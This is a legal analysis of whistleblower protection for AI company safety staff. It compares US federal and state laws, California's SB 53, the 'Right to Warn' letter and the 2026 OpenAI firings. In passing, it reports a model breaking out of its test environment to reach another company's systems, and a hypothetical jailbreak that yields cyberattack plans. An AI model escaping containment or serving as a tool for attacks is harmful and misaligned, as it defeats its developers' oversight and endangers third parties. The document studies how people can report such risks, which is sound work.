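# Whistleblower protection for AI safety reporting: legal gaps, defamation exposure and comparative regimes

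## What is whistleblower protection, and why is it an issue at AI companies?

Whistleblower protection laws prohibit employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. A report covered by these laws is called a protected disclosure, and punishment for making one, such as dismissal or demotion, is called retaliation. In the United States, these laws developed industry by industry. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists federal statutes for workers in aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining, but none for workers at AI companies.

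Most whistleblower laws cover only reports of law-breaking. This gap matters at AI companies because the people who build and test a model usually learn what it can do before anyone else, and some of what they learn is alarming but breaks no law.

Courts in every US state except Montana presume that employment is "at will", meaning that the employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law forbids that particular reason. In those states, a worker fired for speaking up has to find an exception that covers their case. Montana has required good cause since 1987 for dismissing workers who have finished probation. Most countries allow dismissal only for cause, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL).

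The US government's *Termination guidance for employers* includes "retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe workplace practices" among the illegal reasons for a firing, but the protection is narrower than that wording suggests. An NCSL overview, now rather old, counted about seventeen states with whistleblower statutes for private-sector employees in general. In other states, workers had to look for protection in a patchwork of laws on subjects such as accounting fraud and workplace health. An AI model that could help someone attack a power grid also does not make the office where engineers built it an unsafe workplace.

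### A hypothetical case

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a case in which an AI company trains a model that beats its competitors' on many benchmarks. A routine internal safety evaluation then shows that, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting designed to get past a model's safeguards), a user can induce it to plan and execute cyberattacks. The evaluators believe the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company releases the model with added safeguards that employees think anyone could easily circumvent, and it misrepresents the test results in public.

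Bullock and Arnold, who work on AI law, think it highly uncertain whether any of that is illegal. An enterprising prosecutor might stretch a broad federal criminal law to fit after a disaster, but an evaluator who confidentially took the results to a government agency beforehand could lose her job with no clear recourse. They wrote before California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, which changes their conclusions for some employees. Later sections apply each law to this case.

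The evaluator could report both the danger, which may not be illegal, and the company's false account of its tests, which might be, for instance if it misled investors. Wilson and colleagues point out the weakness of relying on the false account: a company that made no public promises about safety could build something just as dangerous, and its staff would have no fraud to report.

A similar incident occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told the government. Members of Congress wrote in a letter,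 which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of new models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

### The four parts of a whistleblower law

Any whistleblower law has to settle who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what they get if the employer retaliates. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) uses five headings because it separates penalties on the company from remedies for the worker, but these four questions are enough to follow most disputes.

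Personal scope is the range of people the law covers. It always includes some employees, and may also include contractors, former staff, board members or unpaid advisers. This matters at AI companies because outside firms do some of the safety testing. If the evaluator in the example works for one of these firms, a statute that covers only the AI company's own employees doesn't protect her.

Material scope is what the report may be about: a breach of law or, under some statutes, a serious danger. The usual test is reasonable belief, which *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in equivalent circumstances. The evaluator would therefore have to show only that her reading of the tests was reasonable, not that the cyberattacks would succeed. Ganz and Koch also warn that because finding dangers is the job of safety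 staff, an employer can argue that an evaluator who reported one was doing her work rather than whistleblowing. Only some states protect this "duty speech".

The reporting channel is the person or body that receives the report. Wilson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recipient:

- the employer, meaning a manager or someone else inside the organisation;
- a government authority, such as a regulator;
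- the public, which takes in the press and everyone else outside the company and the relevant authorities.

Under that definition, telling an independent safety researcher counts as public disclosure, just as telling a newspaper does, even if the conversation is private. Protection for public disclosure is also the hardest to find. International best practice supports such protection when danger is urgent or grave, or when a company persistently ignores wrongdoing. But Ganz and Koch call it unprecedented in the United States and advise American legislators against attempting it.

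A worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue or complain to an agency, and ask for money or the job back. Pay at AI companies complicates the calculation of an award. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. An award based only on salary would replace roughly half of such an engineer's lost pay. They think courts will probably include equity, but existing statutes do not explicitly cover it. A foreign employee faces a more immediate problem, because dismissal can end her right to stay in the country before anyone hears her case.

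### Three separate legal risks

A company can hurt a whistleblower in court as well as at work, and a law against retaliation does not automatically stop it.

The evaluator has probably signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal confidential information, and perhaps a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company even with true or public facts. If she reveals the test results, the company may sue her for breach of contract and, on similar grounds, under trade-secret law. If she also accuses the company of lying about the tests, it may sue her for defamation, a false statement of fact that damaged its reputation. The truth of her report is a defence to defamation but not, by itself, to breach of contract.

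| Risk | What the company does | Does it help that the report was true? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment at work | Dismisses or demotes the worker, or withholds pay or equity | Not by itself. The worker, the subject and the recipient must all fall within a statute, and then a reasonable belief is normally enough |
| Breach of contract | Sues over the disclosure or the criticism | No. A true statement can breach either kind of agreement |
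| Defamation | Sues over harm to its reputation | Yes. Truth defeats the claim, though the worker may have to pay for a defence first |

The Callington ruling, discussed in a law firm's advisory to companies (Arnold & Porter, 2025), shows that a person can be legally protected when giving information to a regulator but not when giving the same information to a reporter. Callington had given confidential information to the media. Judge Wood distinguished that from disclosures to government authorities or in official proceedings, which statutes protect. The judge noted that courts do not accept those statutes as grounds for refusing to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who went to the press.

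Some statutes override contracts. Legislators can go further and grant immunity from civil and criminal liability for a protected disclosure. Ganz and Koch recommend this immunity, but they list it under "additional provisions", separately from the ban on retaliation, and a law can easily include one without the other.

An NDA can deter employees from reporting even when the company's legal claim is weak. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a court might well refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but that nobody can be sure of this beforehand. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous AI employee who had never heard of any government reporting channel and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements anyway. That belief would be enough to keep this person quiet, whatever a court might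 have said later, though a few quotations cannot show how common it is.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

These complaints reached a wide public on 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to accept non-disparagement terms or lose vested equity. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, then still working there. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua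 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

The signatories addressed the companies, not Congress, and asked them to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, and no interference with a critic's vested economic benefits.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
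3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those bodies or with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the boldest. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wrote that until then employees should remain free to go to the public. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reported that OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. The reply did not take up the four requests.

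The letter's signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". This was true of most American law in 2024, although New York already protected some reports of danger to public health or safety. Even a law that covered every danger would leave the evaluator exposed if it did not also deal with her contract.

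The case for listening to insiders rests partly on evidence from other industries. Ganz and Koch cite research in which whistleblowers exposed 40 per cent of fraud, against 16.5 per cent for internal audits. Bullock and Arnold add that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. This evidence comes from fields where the law already defines the wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often a warning about an unregulated danger would prove correct. The better argument is that, without compulsory safety evaluations or outside audits, officials may have no other way to learn what a company's evaluators know. The United States had mostly not required either when Bullock and Arnold wrote.

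The main objection to whistleblower protection is that it could expose secrets. A law that protected every disclosure about advanced models would let a competitor obtain technical designs by hiring an employee. It might also protect someone who, in reporting a potential misuse, published instructions for it. LawAI takes both dangers seriously and proposes protecting confidential reports to government, which need not create either one. That is a reasonable compromise, but it gives up much of what the letter's signatories wanted, because they also wanted to be able to go public if the company and the authorities failed to act.

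### The OpenAI firings of 2026

A dispute at OpenAI has since centered on this kind of outside contact. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff investigating a leak about model designs asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The firings came a week after the staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

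The two sides disagree about why. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni called the firing "pretextual". Wang's case differs in that she says the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she describes as a mistake that she reported at once.

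Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI retaliated. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Even if the researchers' account is entirely right, that conversation would be hard to protect under most American whistleblower laws, because Greenblatt was neither the researchers' employer nor a government official, and the designs that worried them were probably legal. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

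## Which general US laws protect a safety report when no law has been broken?

Of the six general laws that the evaluator might use, only New York Labor Law section 740 clearly protects a report of a danger that breaks no law. The other five (three federal statutes, a California statute and a rule that courts in most states apply to dismissals) all depend on fraud, a crime or some other breach, so she would have to find one in her company's conduct. None of the six reliably covers a report to a newspaper.

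### California and New York compared

Many of the largest AI companies are based in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code applies to private and public employers. It protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation" of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, as quoted by Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's section 740, published by the State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity, policy or practice is unlawful or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

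California and New York both require the employee's belief to be reasonable, but California also requires her to point to a law that she thinks someone broke. In New York, a reasonable belief that there is a danger is enough. Until January 2022, New York employees generally had to show an actual breach of law that also endangered the public.

In California, the evaluator might be protected if she reports that the company gave a false account of the test results, but not if she reports the results alone. Two whistleblower lawyers, Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that general state laws may protect someone who reports fraud or deceptive practices. California forbids misleading advertising, and SB 53 prohibits some false statements about catastrophic risk, so the evaluator would have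 specific statutes to cite.

Section 1102.5 also lets her report to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It applies even if reporting is part of her job, so the "duty speech" argument that Ganz and Koch warn about would fail. The statute also forbids an employer to punish someone because it expects her to report, as CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, explains.

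It also doesn't matter that her managers already know the results. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub worker complained to the owner about her unpaid wages, and the California Supreme Court held that telling him about a violation he already knew of was still a disclosure. In its opinion, published by SCOCAL, the court traced the statute to 1984, when legislators wanted to protect employees who report "crimes or violations of the law". Given that history, a court is unlikely to extend section 1102.5 to reports of dangers that break no law.

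FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* also includes an exception for trade secrets. It lets employers act against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of a trade secret, and a company might well argue that the details of a successful cyberattack test qualify. Wilson and colleagues think that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret even where the testing process is one, so an employee would be safer reporting the finding without the method.

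Section 740 suits her better if she works in New York. It covers current and former employees, and it treats a threat to contact the immigration authorities as retaliation, which matters to foreign staff. It also protects her if she refuses to take part in the activity, for example by declining to help write the misleading account of the tests.

Before going to a public body, such as a regulator, a prosecutor, a court or Congress, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step in five situations, two of which may fit her case. One is an imminent and serious danger to the public, and the other is when a supervisor already knows about the problem and she reasonably believes the supervisor will not act. The remaining three concern concealment of evidence, physical harm and the welfare of a minor.

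It is less certain that a court would call the model a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), New York's highest court held that fraudulent billing was not this kind of danger. A court might therefore give little weight to tens of millions of dollars in damage, but it would give much more to attacks that cut off power to hospitals. Federal courts apply almost the same phrase to government employees, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. New York courts don't have to follow that test, but the evaluator would have a reasonably strong case under it, because the company has released the model and she has seen the attack work. A researcher who feared what next year's model might do would have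 a much weaker case.

Illinois has a similar statute. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on a state report about AI policy, cites the statute's protection for a good-faith belief that an activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". An employee in San Francisco normally can't use either state's law just because her employer has an office in that state.

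### The public-policy exception

Workers in states without a suitable statute have to rely on judge-made law. Wilson and colleagues count forty-four states with a public-policy exception to at-will employment, which lets a worker sue if the employer's reason for firing her violates public policy. But they report that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, so the exception may not protect a warning about cyberattacks when no law has been broken.

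In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a dismissed inspector's claim proceed because federal aviation regulations set safety standards for aircraft parts, and those regulations could supply the public policy his claim required. The company had dismissed Richard Green after he objected to his managers that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. An AI evaluator whose employer releases a model despite its test results is in a similar position, but she has no equivalent regulation to cite because no federal regulation sets a test that an AI model must pass before release.

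Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, suggests that an employee fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might still win such a claim. She could not count on that when deciding whether to speak. The exception also generally covers only dismissal, not demotion or withheld equity. New York does not recognise the exception. Its highest court declined to create one in 1983, and the legislature passed section 740 the following year.

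### Three federal laws on fraud and crime

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which appears in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, bans retaliation against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The list does not include danger to the public. She may report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to investigate misconduct.

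The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides a second claim, with double back pay. It also covers unlisted companies, because they can defraud investors too, but it does not protect employees who report only internally. Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he told senior managers, but not the SEC, about suspected breaches of securities law. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he had no claim under that Act either.

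An evaluator would naturally tell her manager first. At an unlisted company, she has no federal protection for that conversation until she also writes to the SEC, which she must do before the company retaliates. Dodd-Frank then protects her even if the company punishes her for what she told the manager.

The third provision, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), makes it a crime to knowingly harm someone, with intent to retaliate, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. Harm includes interfering with the person's job, and the maximum prison sentence is ten years. The law protects any person, including contractors and former staff, so it covers more people than the other five provisions, but only a prosecutor can enforce it directly.

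Section 1513(e) also requires the information to be truthful, whereas the other statutes accept a reasonable belief. The officer who receives it must work for, act for or advise the federal government, and must have legal authority to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences. An FBI agent qualifies, but a state attorney general ordinarily doesn't, and a government scientist who tests AI models probably doesn't either.

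### Reporting a danger as deceit of investors

Because federal law protects reports of fraud, employees have tried to present safety concerns as fraud. In July 2024 OpenAI employees filed a complaint with the SEC, partly about the company's restrictive agreements with staff, which fall under SEC Rule 21F-17. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees also alleged that OpenAI had committed securities fraud by failing to meet its public safety commitments, which they said amounted to knowingly misrepresenting or omitting facts that mattered to investors. The complaint was still unresolved when Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025.

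The evaluator could make the same argument. If investors bought shares partly because of the company's false account of its tests, her report about cyberattacks is also a report of fraud. A loose precedent is Theranos, an unlisted blood-testing company that the SEC charged in 2018 with misleading investors about what its technology could do.

However, the argument works only if the company has said something false or misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. Staff of a company that made no safety promises would therefore have no deceit to report. A vague assurance that the company takes safety seriously would not help them much, because courts usually treat such language as too general to mislead anyone.

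This rewards companies for promising less. Bullock and Arnold object for the same reason to protecting only reports of broken company policies. They think that limit would "perversely discourage companies from adopting strong internal policies".

Even a clear lie counts only if it matters to investors, and a danger to the public may not matter to them. *Die größten Börsengänge 2027*, a German survey of stock market listings, puts Anthropic's market value at $1.72 trillion. Tens of millions of dollars in damage to other people is small by comparison, although the lawsuits and regulation that followed an attack could cost the company far more. A company could also correct its statement, which would end the deceit, and keep selling the model.

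Wire fraud may offer a slightly wider basis for protection. Section 806 lists it separately, and its victims can be customers who paid for a product because of false assurances. Courts have disagreed over whether an employee must still connect the fraud to shareholders.

### What a stock market listing changes

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies to a company only if it has securities registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 or must file reports under section 15(d) of that Act. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* describes a 2007 case in which a Biomerieux employee told her supervisors that they were failing to follow standards for making and testing medical devices. She tried to use Sarbanes-Oxley by analogy to support a wrongful-dismissal claim, but the court rejected the analogy because Sarbanes-Oxley covers only publicly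 traded companies.

Coverage normally starts shortly before the shares trade. The duty under section 15(d) arises when the SEC declares effective the company's registration statement, the formal document describing the offering. For SpaceX that was 11 June 2026, according to SpaceX (2026), and trading began the next day. SpaceX had acquired the AI developer xAI in February, as GovCon Wire reported. Section 806 also covers xAI's staff if SpaceX includes xAI in its consolidated financial statements, as a parent company normally must. Until Congress expressly added subsidiaries in 2010, their employees could spend years arguing about whether they had a claim.

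Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared its registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares were due to start trading. Under the wording of section 806, coverage seems to depend on the company's status on the day it retaliates. An Anthropic employee dismissed on 18 November for reporting fraud could have had a claim, but would have had no claim if dismissed a day earlier.

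OpenAI remains outside section 806. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but a confidential filing does not trigger the section. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that some things "are likely easier as a private company". NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reported on 5 December that OpenAI had still not set a date, although the Financial Times had reported four days earlier that it was aiming for the first half of 2027. Section 806 was therefore probably unavailable to the three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, whatever they had reported.

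A company can also come under section 806 without listing, because it must register its shares once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people who meet a test of wealth or financial expertise). Shares that employees receive as pay mostly don't count towards the shareholder thresholds, according to SEC staff guidance, so an AI company can give equity to thousands of staff and stay below them. Filing reports voluntarily is not enough to bring a company under section 806. In *Flake v. New World Pasta* (2003), an administrative judge held that the section did not apply to a company that had continued to file some reports after its legal duty lapsed, because its lenders required them.

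Listing also makes it easier to argue that a company deceived investors, because a listed company has to publish its main risks. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. If the evaluator's company warned investors that someone "might" misuse its models for cyberattacks after its own tests had already produced a working attack, she could reasonably report the warning as misleading.

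### Outside evaluators

Developers use outsiders to evaluate their models or red-team them (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses). These outsiders may be freelancers, staffing agency workers or employees of a specialist testing firm, and the laws treat these groups differently.

Section 806 gives fairly broad protection to employees of a testing firm whose client is a listed company. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), two employees of private companies that advised or managed Fidelity's mutual funds had reported suspected fraud. The First Circuit held that the Act protected only a public company's own employees. The Supreme Court reversed, extending protection to employees of private contractors and subcontractors (opinion reproduced by Law.co). It had in mind outside accountants and lawyers, who are often well placed to see a client's fraud. An outside evaluator who finds that a developer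 has misreported her tests is in much the same position. The ruling is less helpful to a freelancer with no employer, and it does not clearly stop a developer from giving its next contract to another firm.

An employee of a company whose only link to listed businesses is selling to them probably can't use *Lawson* to get around the listing requirement. In a 2004 decision included in the Labor Department's digest, an administrative judge ruled that doing financial business with listed companies was not enough to bring an insurer under section 806. The decision predates *Lawson*, but OpenAI staff would face the same objection if they argued that their employer was a contractor to its listed customers.

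California's statute protects employees, according to a notice from CSUDH, a state university, so a genuine freelancer falls outside it. But its wording is not limited to violations by the employee's own company. A testing firm's employee could report a developer's deceptive statements and be protected if her firm dismissed her for it. She could also have a claim against the developer if it counted as a "client employer", which generally means a business that uses a contractor's workers for its usual work on its own premises. Someone who tests a model remotely may not have that claim.

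In New York, section 740 expressly covers individual independent contractors who are not themselves employers, so it could protect a freelance red-teamer hired by the developer who reports the danger. But the danger has to come from an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". An employee of a testing firm would be reporting the activity of her employer's client, and a court could hold that the statute doesn't cover her report.

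The table below applies each law to the evaluator. It assumes that she works in the relevant state and that her belief is reasonable.

| Law | Whom she must tell | Does it cover the danger alone? | Does it cover the false account of the tests? | What if she works for an outside testing firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | A federal agency, Congress, her supervisor or a company investigator | No | Yes, if the company falls under SEC reporting rules and she reasonably sees a listed fraud or a breach of an SEC rule | Probably covered if the developer is listed |
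| Dodd-Frank | The SEC, in writing, before any retaliation | No | Yes, if it may have misled investors, even at an unlisted company | Covered against her own employer; a claim against the developer is doubtful |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | A federal law enforcement officer | No | Only if her information is true and concerns a possible federal offence; she cannot sue under it | Covered on the same terms |
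| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A government agency, or someone with authority at her employer | No | Probably, as a deceptive practice | Covered against her own firm; against the developer only if it is a client employer |
| Public-policy exception | Varies by state | Probably not | Possibly, if she can name a statute that the company broke | Claim against the developer unlikely |
| New York Labor Law 740 | A supervisor; a public body after that, or at once if an exception applies | Probably | Yes, if she reasonably believes it unlawful | Doubtful for the firm's employee; a freelancer hired by the developer is covered |

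## What do California's SB 53 and other state measures add?

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has partly filled the gap in section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. It protects some employees of the biggest AI developers when they report a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. It also puts new duties on the companies, so every employee has more violations to report.

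The Act applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

### Two levels of protection

Any employee may report a violation of SB 53, because the Act leaves section 1102.5 in place. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish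 a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

These duties help the evaluator. If she ran her tests as part of the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, a false summary of the results probably violates the Act, even if the danger she found is too small to count as catastrophic. She no longer has to rely on advertising or securities law to report the company's false account. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that employees can for the first time correct a company's public statements about its safety framework, though only by telling the authorities.

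Only a covered employee may report a danger that involves no violation of law, and she must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk.

| | Any employee | Covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| What she may report | A violation of SB 53 or another law | The same, plus a catastrophic risk that breaks no law |
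| To whom outside the company | A government or law enforcement agency | For a catastrophic risk, the attorney general or a federal authority |
| To whom inside the company | A person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation | For a catastrophic risk, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it |
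| Anonymous channel at a large developer | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |

A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, since assessing risk is her job. An engineer on the product team who read her results might not. The Institute thinks the definition could cover a large share of staff, because critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it causes loss of property, and anyone working on information security helps prevent such theft. But a court could also limit the definition to all or part of the safety team.

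Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year and getting an acknowledgment. A company that chooses letters has to decide who is covered, so an employee who received one would have good evidence that the company considered her covered.

### Where a report can go

A covered employee can go to the authorities without trying the company first. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. Other parts of the Act show that it means California's, because they open that office's whistleblower hotline to covered employees and require the office to report annually to the state legislature on what employees disclose. The US attorney general would count as a federal authority anyway.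 It is less clear whether a member of Congress would, so an employee would be safer writing to a federal agency.

SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports a catastrophic risk that involves no legal violation to the Office of Emergency Services, although the Office receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee can still report a violation there under section 1102.5. SB 53 also does not protect disclosure to the press or the public, even in an emergency, or a conversation with an outside researcher, such as Balesni's with Greenblatt.

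The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says that officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The Institute's criticism that the outside channels lack any requirement of anonymity or confidentiality is therefore too harsh on the hotline. After the initial review, the attorney general may pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Act exempts the report from public records requests.

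According to the Institute, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't give the sample size, so the survey shows that some employees have this doubt but not how common it is. They also report that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert.

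### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. A client alert in the National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), describes the requirement as applying to all frontier developers, but the Act imposes it only on large ones.

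An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith, that is, honestly, that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation. To be protected from retaliation, she needs reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose the evaluator sees a single strange result, honestly fears a catastrophe and reports it anonymously. If a court later decides that one result did not justify her fear, she used the channel properly but has no claim under section 1107.1 against a company that identified and dismissed her.

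The Institute expects that companies could identify many anonymous reporters, especially if only a small group of covered employees can use the channel. The Act does not expressly prohibit companies from trying. An employee with weak evidence might therefore do better to collect more before using the channel.

The Act may leave another gap for reports of dangers that break no law. It protects an internal report to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate, and a compliance lawyer who runs the reporting channel might be neither. A court would probably still protect a report to that lawyer, because the legislature directed that the Act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

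### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
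- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Labor Code definition covers any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), including those trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. A covered employee at a frontier developer could therefore also report a danger from one of its smaller models.

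The Institute objects that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the threshold. That is correct if nobody else is seriously injured, but the Act counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough. A disaster that kills 49 people will usually injure at least two more. The larger problem is that nobody can forecast casualties this precisely. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press in 2025 that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove the scale of the harm. That overstates the test, which is reasonable cause to believe, but an employee who has read only the definition could easily make the same mistake and stay silent.

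The single-incident rule is harder to get around. Suppose a model helps criminals shut down one small hospital after another, and a few patients die each time. The total might reach hundreds, but a covered employee who foresaw this pattern could not report it as a catastrophic risk unless she argued that the attacks formed one incident, perhaps because the same flaw in the model's safeguards made them all possible.

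The evaluator's main problem is that a human starts the attacks she is worried about. The Institute reads the Act as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, no matter how large. The wording leaves some room for argument, because the exclusion depends on whether anyone meaningfully oversees, intervenes in or supervises the model's conduct. A user who types one instruction and leaves the model to break into a power company overnight has hardly supervised the attack. If the user chooses each target and approves each step, the exclusion clearly applies. The weapons category applies regardless of human supervision, so a covered employee can report a model that helps a human make a biological weapon.

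The damage Bullock and Arnold's evaluators expected, tens of millions of dollars, is also far below the $1 billion threshold. To be protected for reporting the danger alone, the evaluator would need good reason to think that crippling critical infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. She would be more likely to be protected if she reported the company's false account of her tests.

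The same threshold would have applied to the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. A model that breaks out of its test environment has evaded its developer's control, but to be protected, the employees would still have needed reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, unless they could point to a violation.

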